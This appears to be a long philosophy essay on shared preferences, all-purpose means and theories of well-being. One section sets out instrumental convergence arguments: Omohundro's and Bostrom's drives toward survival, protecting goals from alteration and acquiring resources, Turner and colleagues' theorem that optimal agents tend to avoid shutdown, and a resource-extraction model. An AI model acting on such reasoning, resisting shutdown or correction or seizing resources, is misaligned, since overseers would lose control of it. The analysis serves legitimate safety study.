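The thesis faces a difficulty similar to the one about Maurice, who could make any preferences consistent by dividing outcomes more finely. Whenever two people in similar circumstances choose differently, an economist can suppose that they differ in some unmeasured skill. Stigler and Becker would reply that their method is more disciplined, because economic theory limits how people can respond to prices, while a change in taste can explain anything. But those limits help only if we can measure the skills and costs separately from the choices they are supposed to explain.

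*De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (2014), which borrows its title from Stigler and Becker, describes an experiment based on their framework. The researchers randomly varied people's opportunities and checked whether this affected their competitiveness, confidence and attitudes to risk. At any one time, these differed considerably from person to person. A defender of common tastes could attribute the differences to earlier circumstances that the researchers did not measure, so the result does not refute the thesis. But it does mean that an adviser cannot assume two people will want to take the same risks.

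### Why members of a sexual species are alike

The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1990) give a biological reason to expect similarity in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*. An adaptation is an inherited feature that spread because it helped ancestors or their relatives to reproduce. A complex adaptation, such as the human reproductive system, needs hundreds or thousands of genes working together. But sexual reproduction separates these genes, because a child gets a random half of each parent's. If only some people carried the genes for a complex adaptation, their children would usually inherit some of the necessary genes and lack the rest. Parents can pass on such an adaptation reliably only if almost everyone carries almost all the genes for it.

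In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this with an adaptation that needs six genes. If 10% of people carry each gene, independently of the others, only one person in a million has all six (0.1⁶). Natural selection can hardly favour such a rare combination. If 99% of people carry each gene, about 94% have all six.

Yudkowsky adds that complex adaptations must evolve gene by gene. When one gene is useful only in the presence of another, he argues, there is little selection for it until the other is nearly universal. A reader objected that "nearly universal" is too strong, because if a fifth of the population has the first gene, the second still gets a fifth of its full advantage, which may be enough for it to spread if it does no harm by itself. The objection seems right about how adaptations begin, but it does not affect the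 arithmetic for a complex adaptation that already exists.

The differences between men and women largely fit the argument, because both sexes carry nearly all the genes for building either kind of body, and a gene on the Y chromosome acts as a switch between the two. Tooby and Cosmides accept that a switch of this kind, or an early experience, could also set people on different psychological paths. They rule out a personality type that depends on many genes found only in people of that type.

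The same reasoning applies to the brain if it contains complex adaptations. Yudkowsky points to the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of psychological traits found in every known culture, such as storytelling, making promises and sexual jealousy. Anthropologists would hardly think these traits worth reporting in a newly discovered people.

However, Tooby and Cosmides expect people to differ in degree. Everyone has a stomach, but stomachs vary in size and shape. Similarly, they believe that all humans have a psychological mechanism that regulates aggression, but that some people lose their tempers more easily. They expect many tastes, talents and thresholds to vary in this way too. They attribute much of the underlying genetic variety to disease, and compare people to houses with the same floor plan built of wood, brick or stone, where termites that eat the wooden house cannot eat the others.

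Differences in degree matter a great deal for advice. Two people may have inherited the same mechanism for weighing danger, but if one is slightly more sensitive to danger, she should turn down some gambles that the other should accept. The same mechanism can also produce different behaviour in different surroundings. Tooby and Cosmides think, for instance, that a person might do well to be aggressive where others exploit the passive, and peaceful where others punish aggression. In the introduction to *The Adapted Mind*, a later collection that they edited with Jerome Barkow, they write that human nature is universal mainly in its evolved mechanisms, and much less in cultural behaviour. The biological argument therefore supports Harsanyi's claim about basic desires better than it supports any claim about how people rank their options.

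Even if people share preferences, what they want may not be good for them. Natural selection favours whatever promotes reproduction, and Tooby and Cosmides note that this is a very different standard from happiness, health or long life. For example, sexual jealousy may be universal because jealous ancestors had more descendants, even if it made them miserable.

### Minds with another origin

The argument depends on a shared pool of genes that reproduction keeps mixing, so it shows only that members of one species resemble each other. Different species do not exchange genes, and the genes of one need not work with those of another. Tooby and Cosmides use the smell of excrement, which repels people and attracts dung flies, to show that an animal's response depends on the design of its mind.

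If an intelligent species on another planet reproduces sexually, then by the same reasoning its members should have much in common with one another. But we couldn't infer from this whether they would enjoy friendship or want to understand the world.

Artificial minds need not resemble even one another. Engineers can redesign many parts at once, whereas evolution builds a complex organ through many small changes, each of which has to work with the existing parts. Yudkowsky's *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008) places all humans in a tiny dot on a map of possible minds, and suggests that two AI designs might differ more from each other than a person does from a petunia. He says that any claim about all minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. He thinks people make such claims mainly because they imagine themselves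 in the other mind's place.

That number counts possible designs, most of which nobody will ever build, so it is weak evidence of what the minds that exist will want. Someone who builds a machine to work with people may deliberately give it some human preferences. Other mammals may share some of our preferences because they inherited parts of their brains from the same ancestors. These are reasons to expect similarity in particular cases, and each case needs its own evidence.

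A claim that has many chances to be false may still be true. For example, no agent that prefers more money to less should choose a bet that pays less whichever way the coin lands, and we know this without examining any minds. Yudkowsky's count gives us good reason to distrust generalisations based only on our experience of people. Harsanyi's list of basic desires is one of these, but he did not extend it beyond human beings.

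### Sharing a kind of preference

Even humans who want the same kind of thing may disagree about what should happen. Ann and Ben are both hungry, and there is one loaf. Each wants "that I eat", but "I" refers to Ann when she says it and to Ben when he does. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of the share of the loaf they eat.

| What happens | Ann's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
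| Ann eats the whole loaf | 1 | 0 |
| They eat half each | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Ben eats the whole loaf | 0 | 1 |
| The loaf goes mouldy | 0 | 0 |

The same rule generates both columns, yet Ann and Ben rank the first three states of the world in opposite orders. Kant made the point with two kings who fought because their tastes were so alike. Francis I of France declared that he wanted just what his fellow king Charles wanted, meaning Milan.

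Most of the desires on Harsanyi's list are of this kind. People want their own health and security, and parents want *their* children to do well. General advice about such things can be good for each person separately but useless if everybody takes it. For example, if the baker has only one loaf, "get to the baker's early" is good advice for either Ann or Ben, but if both follow it, neither gains an advantage over the other.

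Stigler and Becker describe something similar in their account of fashion. They suggest that people buy fashionable things to gain social distinction, which is scarce, so one person's gain usually means a loss for others. When others spend more on clothes, each person has to spend more just to keep her place. Dressing well might therefore benefit someone who did it alone, but if everyone did it, they would all spend more without gaining distinction. Health is different, at least when treatment is plentiful, because one patient's recovery does not make another patient ill.

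Ann and Ben would both rather halve the loaf than let it go mouldy, but they share no preference that settles who should get more of it. To work out what is best for the two of them together, someone would have to compare Ann's gain with Ben's loss. The table gives no basis for that comparison, because the numbers in its two columns have no common unit.

### Preferences in 76 countries

Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries, using questions they had validated by experiment. The survey measured patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, and readiness to return favours and to punish unfair treatment. The data allow comparisons between individuals and between countries.

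Preferences differed substantially between countries, but they differed even more between people within the same country. So an adviser who knows only where someone lives doesn't know much about how patient or cautious she is. Preferences also varied with age, gender and cognitive ability, and some of those patterns differed from country to country. A rule such as "older people should take fewer risks" might therefore suit the average person in one country better than in another.

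These answers seem to reflect more than how people fill in questionnaires. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* reports that, within countries, preferences were correlated with saving decisions, work choices and behaviour that benefits others. Between countries, they were correlated with income per head, entrepreneurial activity and the frequency of armed conflict. These correlations do not establish that the preferences came first. For example, someone who has had to live from day to day may have learned to be impatient.

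The findings fit Harsanyi's position fairly well, since he expected people to differ in their priorities and the survey measured tradeoffs, such as a reward now against a larger one later. It didn't measure whether people wanted health or friendship at all, so it neither confirms nor refutes his list of basic desires.

Stigler and Becker claimed that assuming differences in taste had never helped explain any significant behaviour, and they especially doubted that people care less about the future simply because it is the future. But if measured preferences correlate with how people save, differences in taste may explain more than they thought. They could answer that people's circumstances produced both the preferences and the savings.

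Income alone probably cannot explain why willingness to take risks differs between countries. *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, a blog summary of related work by Becker, Falk and others, reports that richer people within a country are often more willing to take risks than poorer people, yet the average willingness is frequently lower in more developed countries. Perhaps some other difference between the countries outweighs the effect of money. A blog post is weak evidence, but it suggests that a general rule about wealth and risk among individuals could fail when an adviser applies it to nations.

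Research on human universals has often relied on much narrower samples. Ryan and Jethá (2005), in *Universal human traits*, objected that evolutionary psychologists habitually study undergraduates, which throws serious doubt on conclusions about the species. They also complained that claims of universality lacked data from foraging societies, which matter because humans lived by foraging for most of their history. A survey of 76 countries covers a far broader range of people than undergraduates, but it may not tell us much about the few who still forage. The objection is weaker for traits that anthropologists have observed in every known culture, such as storytelling, than for claims about how much people want something, which need careful measurement.

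### How far agreement can take an adviser

Someone could object that people agree on a list like Harsanyi's only because it is vague. Nearly everyone will say that family and work both matter, but that doesn't help anyone decide whether to spend the evening with family or at work.

How much of a problem this is depends on how far people's priorities differ. Suppose a person has ten hours to divide between her family and her job, and that her utility is

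w × ln F + (1 − w) × ln J,

where F is the number of hours for her family, J is the number for her job, and w is the weight she gives to her family. She does best when F is 10w, so someone with a weight of 0.3 should spend three hours with her family, and someone with a weight of 0.7 should spend seven.

If everybody's weight lies between 0.3 and 0.7, some general advice is possible. Anyone who spends only one hour with her family would do better to spend three, and anyone who spends nine would do better to spend seven, whatever her exact weight. Between three and seven hours, no general advice is possible because every division is best for somebody. If the weights range from 0.05 to 0.95, the only advice that holds for everyone is to give each side at least half an hour.

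So agreement on broad headings supports advice against extremes, but that advice becomes weaker the more people's priorities differ. The 76-country survey suggests that people differ quite a lot in patience and attitudes to risk. An adviser can still give general advice about risk if one option is good enough, as a sure 130 was for both the person with logarithmic utility and the paperclip maker. But she should be wary of telling everyone how much to save, or what share of their money to invest in something that might fail.

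General advice is easier to justify when one option is better in some way that people care about and no worse in any other. Ron's drugs meet this condition if A does not cost more or have worse side effects. If it does, Ron has to decide how much his recovery is worth to him, and other patients may decide differently. Doctors give a lot of general advice because patients share an aim and lack information about how to achieve it. They tell patients much about the drugs and very little about the patients' own preferences.

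Common desires can also support a presumption, which an adviser should drop when she learns more about the person. Since most people value friendship once they have experienced it, someone without friends has good reason to try to make some, though he may not enjoy having them. Harsanyi discusses a similar case of a man who dislikes caviar but would love it if he trained his palate. Harsanyi says the accurate description of the man's informed preferences is that he likes caviar with a trained palate and dislikes it with an untrained one. It would be a mistake to serve him caviar this evening on the grounds that well-informed people enjoy it, though he might be glad to learn that he can acquire the taste.

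Some useful advice helps people find out what they prefer. Harsanyi observes that people tend to repeat whatever has satisfied them before, often after trying only a few alternatives. A man who drinks coffee every morning knows he likes it, but not whether he would like another drink more. This hardly matters for drinks, and the habit saves him time. The possible loss is much larger for a career or a marriage, so it makes sense to investigate those more carefully, whatever one turns out to want.

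Harsanyi's last example is Peter, who could become a good mathematician or a good historian, and chooses history because he expects to find it more satisfying. An observer might reasonably tell him that he has overestimated his talent for history, that his enthusiasm may not last, or that historians have trouble finding jobs. But Harsanyi thinks it would be inappropriate to object that mathematics is the more valuable subject if Peter doesn't want to choose his career on that basis. An adviser who knew only that Peter was human could tell him to consider his talent, his enthusiasm and the job market before deciding, but she would have to ask him what he wanted before she could say which career was better for him.

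## The view that some means serve almost any goal

An adviser who did not know whether Peter wanted to be a mathematician or a historian could still tell him to look after his health and keep some savings, because both would help in either career. Some philosophers and AI researchers have argued that such advice applies to people with almost any plan of life, or even to almost any agent.

### Hobbes and Rawls on all-purpose means

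In chapter 10 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes defines a person's power as his present means to obtain "some future apparent good". "Apparent" means that the good only has to seem good to the person who wants it, so the definition covers the means to any end. Hobbes counts unusual strength, prudence and eloquence among the natural powers. He calls riches, reputation and friends instrumental powers, which people use to acquire more power. He compares power to a heavy body that moves faster the further it goes.

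Hobbes recognises that a thing's usefulness depends on circumstances. Riches are power if their owner is generous, because generosity wins him friends and servants, but without it they expose him to envy. In chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes attributes to all mankind a restless desire for power that ends only in death. He thinks people sometimes seek more power because they hope for greater pleasures, but also because even someone who would be content with a moderate amount cannot be sure of keeping it unless he acquires more. The second reason is much stronger for a person with dangerous neighbours than for one who lives alone on an island.

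The political philosopher John Rawls used a similar idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His "primary goods" are things that a rational person is presumed to want whatever else he wants, such as liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the basis for self-respect. Rawls needed them for a thought experiment in which people choose principles for their society without knowing their own place in it or what they will want from life. They would have little basis for choosing unless they could assume that certain things would be useful to them in any case. Rawls accepted that some of them might later find that they did not want more wealth, perhaps for religious reasons, but he thought they should still ask for more, since nobody would force them to take it.

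Adina Schwartz objected in *Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods* (1973) that more wealth does not serve every plan of life. Her example is a socialist who believes that people realise themselves through their work. He needs some wealth, but anything beyond a modest amount does not help him live the life he thinks good. He could refuse the surplus, as Rawls suggests, but he would still have to live in a society organised around getting more wealth. He might reasonably think this worse for him than living in a poorer society.

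Rawls replied in *Fairness to Goodness* (1975), and in later work he redefined primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens who cooperate over a complete life. The list then depends partly on an ideal of citizenship, so the socialist is no longer a counterexample. Rawls can say that the socialist needs an income as a citizen, whatever he thinks of wealth. This may be a good answer for a theory of justice, but it gives up the more general claim that some means serve almost any goal. An account of what citizens need does not establish what would be useful to a hermit, or to an agent that belongs to no society.

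### Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. This claim about machines is broader than Rawls's original claim about people. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. The two papers' lists of these tendencies overlap, and each item has its own reason.

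- Survival: an agent that still exists tomorrow can do more to achieve its goal. Omohundro's example is a chess-playing robot, which will never play again if someone destroys it.
- Keeping its final goals: an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that an arsonist alters so that it enjoys burning books. It would then destroy its own collection, so before the change it has a reason to prevent it.
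- Self-improvement: an agent pays the cost of an improvement once, and the improvement helps with everything it does afterwards. Bostrom's version is that better reasoning leads to better decisions.
- Consistent preferences: an agent with circular preferences may lose money as the candidate in the dean's office did. Omohundro therefore expects self-improving systems to move towards maximising expected utility.
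- An accurate measure of success: a paperclip maker that tampered with its own counter would record more clips without making any. Omohundro expects most systems to protect their measurements from such corruption.
- Better technology: Bostrom includes this because it lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same materials.
- Resources: all computation and physical action require space, time, matter and energy, so Omohundro thinks that having more of them would help with almost any goal. He adds a drive to use them efficiently.

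Bostrom describes several cases in which an agent might change its final goals. It might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they will make deals with it. It might already want to become more compassionate. Or it might delete part of its utility function because storing it takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. An agent may also have less reason to survive. A program that can copy itself may lose little when one copy stops, so Bostrom thinks that keeping its final goals is in a sense more fundamental for such an agent than keeping any particular body. His argument for survival also applies only to goals that extend into the future, so it gives the milk-fetcher no reason to keep running once it has delivered its milk.

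These arguments do not attribute greed, fear or ambition to the agent. Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is unhelpful because it suggests an urge that the agent might struggle to resist. He points out that most people in modern societies have good reason to file a tax return, since this avoids trouble that would interfere with many of their other goals, but we would not normally say that they have a drive to file one. Similarly, a chess program does not fear losing its queen. It protects the queen because it is more likely to win from positions in which it still has one.

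Bostrom's thesis combines two claims. The usefulness claim is that having certain things would help with most final goals. The pursuit claim is that, for most final goals, an agent with that goal would therefore try to get those things. Several philosophers, including Thorstad (2026) in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, dispute that the second claim follows from the first. The usefulness claim also needs support, since Omohundro and Bostrom argue for it mainly by example. Mathematical results support parts of it, though their assumptions differ.

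### Shadow prices

In the simplest case, an agent chooses the best option from a set. If the set grows, the old best option is still there, so the agent can do at least as well as before. A larger budget adds options in this way. More generally, loosening a constraint never lowers the best attainable utility.

The shadow price of a limited resource is how much an agent's best attainable utility rises when it gets one more unit. By the argument above, it can never be negative. The person who divides her money between two goods gets a utility of 2 ln(m/2) from a budget of m. The slope is 2/m, so at a budget of 100 another unit raises her utility by about 0.02. The shadow prices for the other two agents from the earlier example are very different at the same budget.

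| Agent | Best attainable utility with 100 | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 ln 50 ≈ 7.82 | 0.02 |
| Paperclip maker | 10,000 | 100 |
| Milk-fetcher | 1 | 0 |

The result rules out a negative shadow price but allows a shadow price of zero, so it does not imply that more of a resource always helps. At a budget of 2, another unit would let the milk-fetcher buy its milk and raise its utility from 0 to 1. At 100, it can already buy the milk, so more units would not raise its utility.

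Positive shadow prices are not comparable between agents, because the agents' utility scales share no unit. The paperclip maker's shadow price is 5,000 times the person's, but this does not mean that it needs the money more. Comparisons for a single agent are meaningful. The person's shadow price at a budget of 50 is 0.04, so an extra unit would be worth twice as much to her then. The milk-fetcher's shadow price of zero is also meaningful, because no change of scale can make it positive.

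The result assumes almost nothing about what the agent wants, but it assumes that extra options are harmless if the agent does not use them. This can fail when other agents know what options the agent has. A shopkeeper who cannot open his own safe may be better off than one who can, because robbers have less reason to threaten him. It can also fail if the agent does not expect to choose well. Someone trying to stop smoking may prefer a house without cigarettes. Schwartz's socialist is a different case because he objects partly to the society that produces the wealth, and he would still live in that society if he gave away his share.

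A shadow price also leaves out the utility lost in getting the resource. If an extra unit of money would raise a person's utility by 0.02, but the work needed to earn it would lower her utility by 0.03, she should not do the work.

### Good's theorem on free information

The statistician I. J. Good published a similar result about information in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). If an agent can get information without giving anything up, doing so before a decision never lowers the agent's expected utility, and raises it if the agent might learn something that makes a different act better.

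In the umbrella example, the chance of rain was 60%, and the walker's first set of utilities was 10 for staying dry without an umbrella, 5 for staying dry with one, and 0 for getting wet. Her best choice was to take the umbrella, which had an expected utility of 5. Now suppose she can check a free forecast that is right 80% of the time, whether or not it will rain.

| Forecast | Chance of this forecast | Chance of rain given the forecast | Best act | Expected utility |
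|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.56 | 86% | Take the umbrella | 5 |
| Dry | 0.44 | 27% | Leave it | 7.27 |

Her expected utility before she looks is 0.56 × 5 + 0.44 × 7.27 = 6, an improvement of 1. A worse forecast might not help. If it were right only 55% of the time, the chance of rain would still be about 55% after a forecast of dry weather, so she would take the umbrella either way. Her expected utility would still be 5.

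The proof is like the one for shadow prices. The walker can always ignore the forecast and do what she would have done without it, which gives her the same expected utility as before. If she instead chooses the best act after each forecast, she can only do better. In symbols,

Σ P(e) × max EU(A, given e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × EU(A, given e),

where e is what the agent might learn, and each maximum is over the acts A that the agent can choose. On the left the agent can choose a different act for each e, and on the right it must choose a single act for all of them.

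The theorem is about expected results, so a free forecast can still leave the agent worse off. There is a 12% chance that dry weather is forecast but it rains. The walker then leaves her umbrella at home and gets wet, which would not have happened if she hadn't looked at the forecast.

Good's theorem assumes that the agent revises its probabilities correctly and then chooses the best act. It also assumes that getting the information has no other effects. Learning the murderer's name on page 10 of a detective novel provides free information, but it changes the experience of reading the book. A card player who is seen looking at his opponents' cards may find that nobody will play with him. Apart from such cases, the theorem applies to an agent with any utility function, though the information, like money, may have zero value.

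### The theorem of Turner and colleagues

The results so far show that more options and free information are harmless for agents that meet certain conditions, but they do not show how many goals make survival useful. In the earlier example of a machine that can repair itself, infinitely many utility functions favoured repair and infinitely many opposed it. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, the AI safety researchers Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) found a way to compare acts by which is better for more of the possible goals.

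The model of the world is a Markov decision process with a finite number of states. At each step, the agent's action and its current state determine the next state, or the probability of each possible next state. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to every state. The agent may care less about later rewards, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that gives the agent the highest possible total reward after this discounting.

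In the main example, the agent starts outside two rooms. It can go left, go right or shut down permanently, and it can never return to the start. The room on the right has two places, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. The room on the left also has two places, but the agent can stay only in the lower one. If it visits the upper one, it must then return to the lower one.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s,

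Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward for being in s, V(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from s, and the average covers a range of possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot do anything about that reward. The factor at the front converts a total over many steps into an amount per step.

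Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down gets the reward for a single state forever, which is 1/2 on average, so its power is 1/2. In either place on the right, the agent can choose whichever of the two places has the higher reward. The higher of two such numbers is 2/3 on average, so its power is 2/3. In the lower place on the left, its power is about 0.59 when γ is 0.9. This is less than on the right because the agent cannot stay in the upper place even when the reward there is higher.

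These numbers depend on how likely each reward function is. If the agent were certain to receive a reward only for being shut down, the shutdown state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore also look for a comparison that holds whatever reward function we start with. They take a reward function and relabel the states in every possible way, which produces a family of reward functions that assign the same rewards to different states. They say that "most reward functions" favour going right over going left if, in every such family, at least as many members strictly favour right as strictly favour left.

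We can see why by swapping the rewards of the two lower places and the rewards of the two upper places. To keep the numbers simple, we assume the agent cares only about its long-run average reward.

| Reward function | Lower left | Upper left | Lower right | Upper right | Better room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Left |
| A after the swap | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | Right |
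| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Right |
| B after the swap | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Right |

Under A, the agent should go left and stay in the lower place. After the swap, it can do the same on the right. The swap turns every reward function that favours left into one that favours right, because the agent can do anything on the right that it could do on the left. But the swap does not always turn a reward function that favours right into one that favours left. Under B, the agent should go right and stay in the upper place. After the swap, the reward of 0.9 is in the upper place on the left, where the agent cannot stay. The best it can do on the left is move back and forth for an average of 0.5, so it should still go right and take 0.6. Reward functions that favour left can therefore never outnumber those that favour right.

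Shutting down is best even less often. It is best in the long run only if its reward is at least as high as the reward in each of the other three places where the agent can stay. If all the rewards are different, the shutdown state has the highest of the four in exactly a quarter of the relabellings, so shutting down is best in at most a quarter of them. The fraction falls as the number of other places to stay rises. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man, in which a player who avoids the ghosts can reach thousands of situations and a player who is caught can reach only one. They conclude that, for most reward functions, a policy that maximises average reward will avoid being caught immediately, even though most of those functions have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

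For the machine that can repair itself, whether most utility functions favor running depends on how we describe the states. If the only states are "running" and "stopped", swapping their utilities turns each preference for running into a preference for stopping, so neither preference has a majority. Running gains an advantage only if we count the different things the machine could do while running as separate states.

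An action that leads to less power can be optimal more often than one that leads to more. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a power of 2/3. When the rewards are random, the second action is optimal two thirds of the time. Power is an average over reward functions, so a large advantage under a few of them can raise a state's power even if going there is suboptimal under most of them.

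The theorem about the two rooms assumes a finite world in which the agent can observe the current state and always follows an optimal policy. The agent's goal must be expressed as rewards for being in states. One set of options must contain an exact copy of the other after relabelling, which irregular chance events can prevent. The result about shutdown also requires that the agent care about its long-run average reward and that shutting down lead to a single state it can never leave.

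Counting relabellings also gives each one equal weight, although some may be much more likely than others. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and note that designers usually try to choose a good reward function. They say their results do not prove that superintelligent AI systems will seek power. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later drop the assumption that the agent's policy is optimal and consider other ways of making decisions, including random choice and choices that depend on learning. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* develops the idea in a more general setting.

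### Benson-Tilsen and Soares on resources

Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would tend to accumulate resources. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, an earlier paper by the AI safety researchers Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), models resources directly. In the model, the universe consists of separate regions, and the resources an agent holds determine what it can do in each. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the final state of each region.

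Suppose an agent does not care what happens in one region but can extract resources there without any permanent loss. If those resources would help it do better elsewhere, every optimal strategy includes extracting some. If they would neither help nor harm it, at least one optimal strategy includes extracting some, but others may leave the region alone. So an agent like the milk-fetcher, which already has all it needs, has no reason to prefer extracting resources over leaving them, or the reverse.

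Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the result with a universe made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or burnt. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, and spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose there are four 0s in a region it cares about and four bits in a region it doesn't care about. It can burn all four bits in the second region and use the energy to turn all four 0s into 1s. If it left the second region alone, it would have to burn two of the 0s in the first region to change the other two, and would end up with only two 1s.

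An agent that cares about a region does not necessarily protect it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that the agent will still extract resources from the region if the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there. In the universe of bits, an agent that cares about a region changes it to suit its own preferences, so anyone living there who wanted the bits in a particular pattern would probably not get it.

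The model can be used to assess the suggestion that powerful agents would trade with humans rather than take resources from them. In the model, an agent trades only if it gains more by trading than by any other means, including force. An agent that was not much stronger than its neighbours might therefore trade with them, because taking their resources would use up too many of its own.

In their model, Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that regions affect one another only through the agent's resources, and that the agent cares only about the regions' final states. The model therefore doesn't cover an agent that objects to stealing even when the theft doesn't change the final outcome. The agent is also not part of the universe it acts on, so the model can represent its destruction only crudely, for example as a state in which its actions no longer have any effect. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also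 assume that the agent finds the best strategy available, and they say that a model of agents with limited abilities might reveal other common instrumental goals, such as acquiring computing power.

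## The view that an agent's good is not fixed by its preferences

Resources and information help an agent get what it wants, but what it wants may not be good for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, philosophers most commonly use "well-being" to mean what is ultimately good for a person rather than merely useful to her.

The theory of well-being closest to utility theory says that a person's well-being consists in the satisfaction of her preferences. If so, an accurate utility function ranks outcomes by how good they are for that person. Philips (2001) rejects this theory in *Preference Satisfaction and the Good*, but acknowledges its appeal to economists and philosophers. Under the theory, nobody has to defend a ranking of truth, beauty and friendship, and everyone's tastes count equally, so stock car racing can be as good as poetry. According to the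 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, few people think that satisfying just any preference adds to well-being.

### Three kinds of counterexample

Ron, the patient with pneumonia, preferred a useless drug because he was wrong about what it would do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *AI Wellbeing* gives a similar example of someone who wants a slice of cherry pie without knowing she is allergic to cherries. Decision theory can handle such cases because her mistake affects her probabilities, not her utilities. If her utility function covers complete outcomes, it already ranks "pie and an allergic reaction" below "no pie".

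Other preferences do not depend on a mistake about consequences. Philips describes severely depressed people who want above all to stay in bed and be left alone, and who do not care about their health or happiness. Knowing all the consequences might not change what they prefer. If well-being is preference satisfaction, they are better off ill in bed than healthy and walking in the woods.

Deprivation can also change what people want. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women in a desert area of southern India who were badly undernourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They had known nothing else, and they did not consider their conditions unhealthy until a government programme taught them otherwise. Philosophers call preferences that shrink to fit what is available "adaptive". If satisfying preferences were all that mattered, persuading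 people to want less would do them as much good as giving them clean water.

A third problem concerns preferences about other people. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has a disease that seems fatal. He strongly wants her to recover, but they never meet again and he forgets about her. Years later she recovers, and he never hears of it. His preference has been satisfied, but it is hard to believe that this makes his own life any better.

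### What the repairs cost

The usual reply to the cherry pie example is to count only informed preferences, as Harsanyi did. Philips objects that this gives up much of what made the theory attractive, because if some preferences are better informed than others, poetry may turn out to be better than stock car racing after all. He also argues that a merely hypothetical preference is not a preference. A child in a remote New Guinea village who has no idea what a ranch is might prefer life on a Montana ranch if she knew all about it. She might be better off living there, but not because she had got something she wanted.

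Philips thinks that we discard ill-informed preferences because they are likely to miss what is good for us. If so, we would want things because they are good, as Scanlon held. A desire theorist can reply that the woman with the allergy has her own reason to discard her wish for pie, since she does not want to be ill, and that we can explain this without an independent standard of her good. The reply works less well for the depressed person, who may know all the facts and still want to stay in bed. Information helped the women in Nussbaum's example, but someone who grew up believing that she deserved little might learn that others had more and still not want it for herself.

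To deal with the stranger, desire theorists can restrict their theory to preferences about a person's own life, but it is hard to decide which preferences those are. A mother in exile wants her children to do well, and they fail without her ever finding out. Her wish is about them, but it is also a wish to have been a successful parent. If her wish counts, a researcher's wish to be the person who cured malaria should probably count too, though his wish that somebody cure it may not. Whether the cure benefits him would then depend on how his wish is worded. If no such preferences count, people's most important projects add nothing to their lives unless the projects also make them happier or healthier.

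A theory that adds up satisfied preferences faces a problem even if it counts only preferences about one's own life. Parfit imagines an offer of a harmless, freely available drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for another injection every morning. If each satisfied desire adds 10 to a person's well-being, forty years of injections add 146,000, yet most people would refuse the offer. Parfit suggested counting only global preferences, which are about how one's life goes as a whole, and most people prefer a life without the addiction.

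Someone who ranks two lives directly also does not have to choose how to count satisfied preferences. Philips compares a gardener who has few preferences and satisfies most of them with a city professional who has many more and satisfies a smaller share. If the gardener satisfies 18 out of 20 and the professional 70 out of 100, the gardener does better by percentage, but the professional does better by the number satisfied minus the number frustrated (40 against 16).

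In *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025), Plant argues that the global desire theory is the same as the view, popular among social scientists, that well-being is satisfaction with one's life. He thinks it is the only kind of theory on which individuals really decide what makes their lives go well. But people can adapt to deprivation when they judge their lives as a whole, just as they can when they judge something specific like their water. The theory also leaves it unclear how anything could be good for a baby or a dog, which presumably has no view about its life as a whole.

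### Pleasure and objective goods

The two main alternatives to desire theories are hedonism and objective-list theories. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and not pain. They can explain why the stranger's recovery does nothing for someone who never hears of it, and why the drug is worthless. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite Fred Feldman's example of Stoicus, who wants only peace and quiet. He gets it, feels no sensory pleasure or pain, and dies content. His life seems to have gone well. A hedonist can answer that Stoicus took pleasure in his quiet life, but this stretches "pleasure" to cover any favourable attitude.

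Robert Nozick's experience machine is a harder case for hedonists. The machine would give its user any experiences she liked but cut her off completely from the real world. Many people judge that life in the machine would be worse than life outside it, however pleasant the experiences.

Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, make a life better whether or not the person wants them. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, attributes interest in these theories to the difficulties that hedonism and desire theories face. Objective-list theories allow an adviser to tell the depressed person that recovering would be good for him even though he does not care. However, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that someone has to decide what goes on the list and whether it is permissible to override people who disagree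 with it. The philosopher Peter Railton argued that whatever is good for a person must be something she would find attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. A list that includes friendship seems to fail this test for a hermit who would not find friendship attractive even then.

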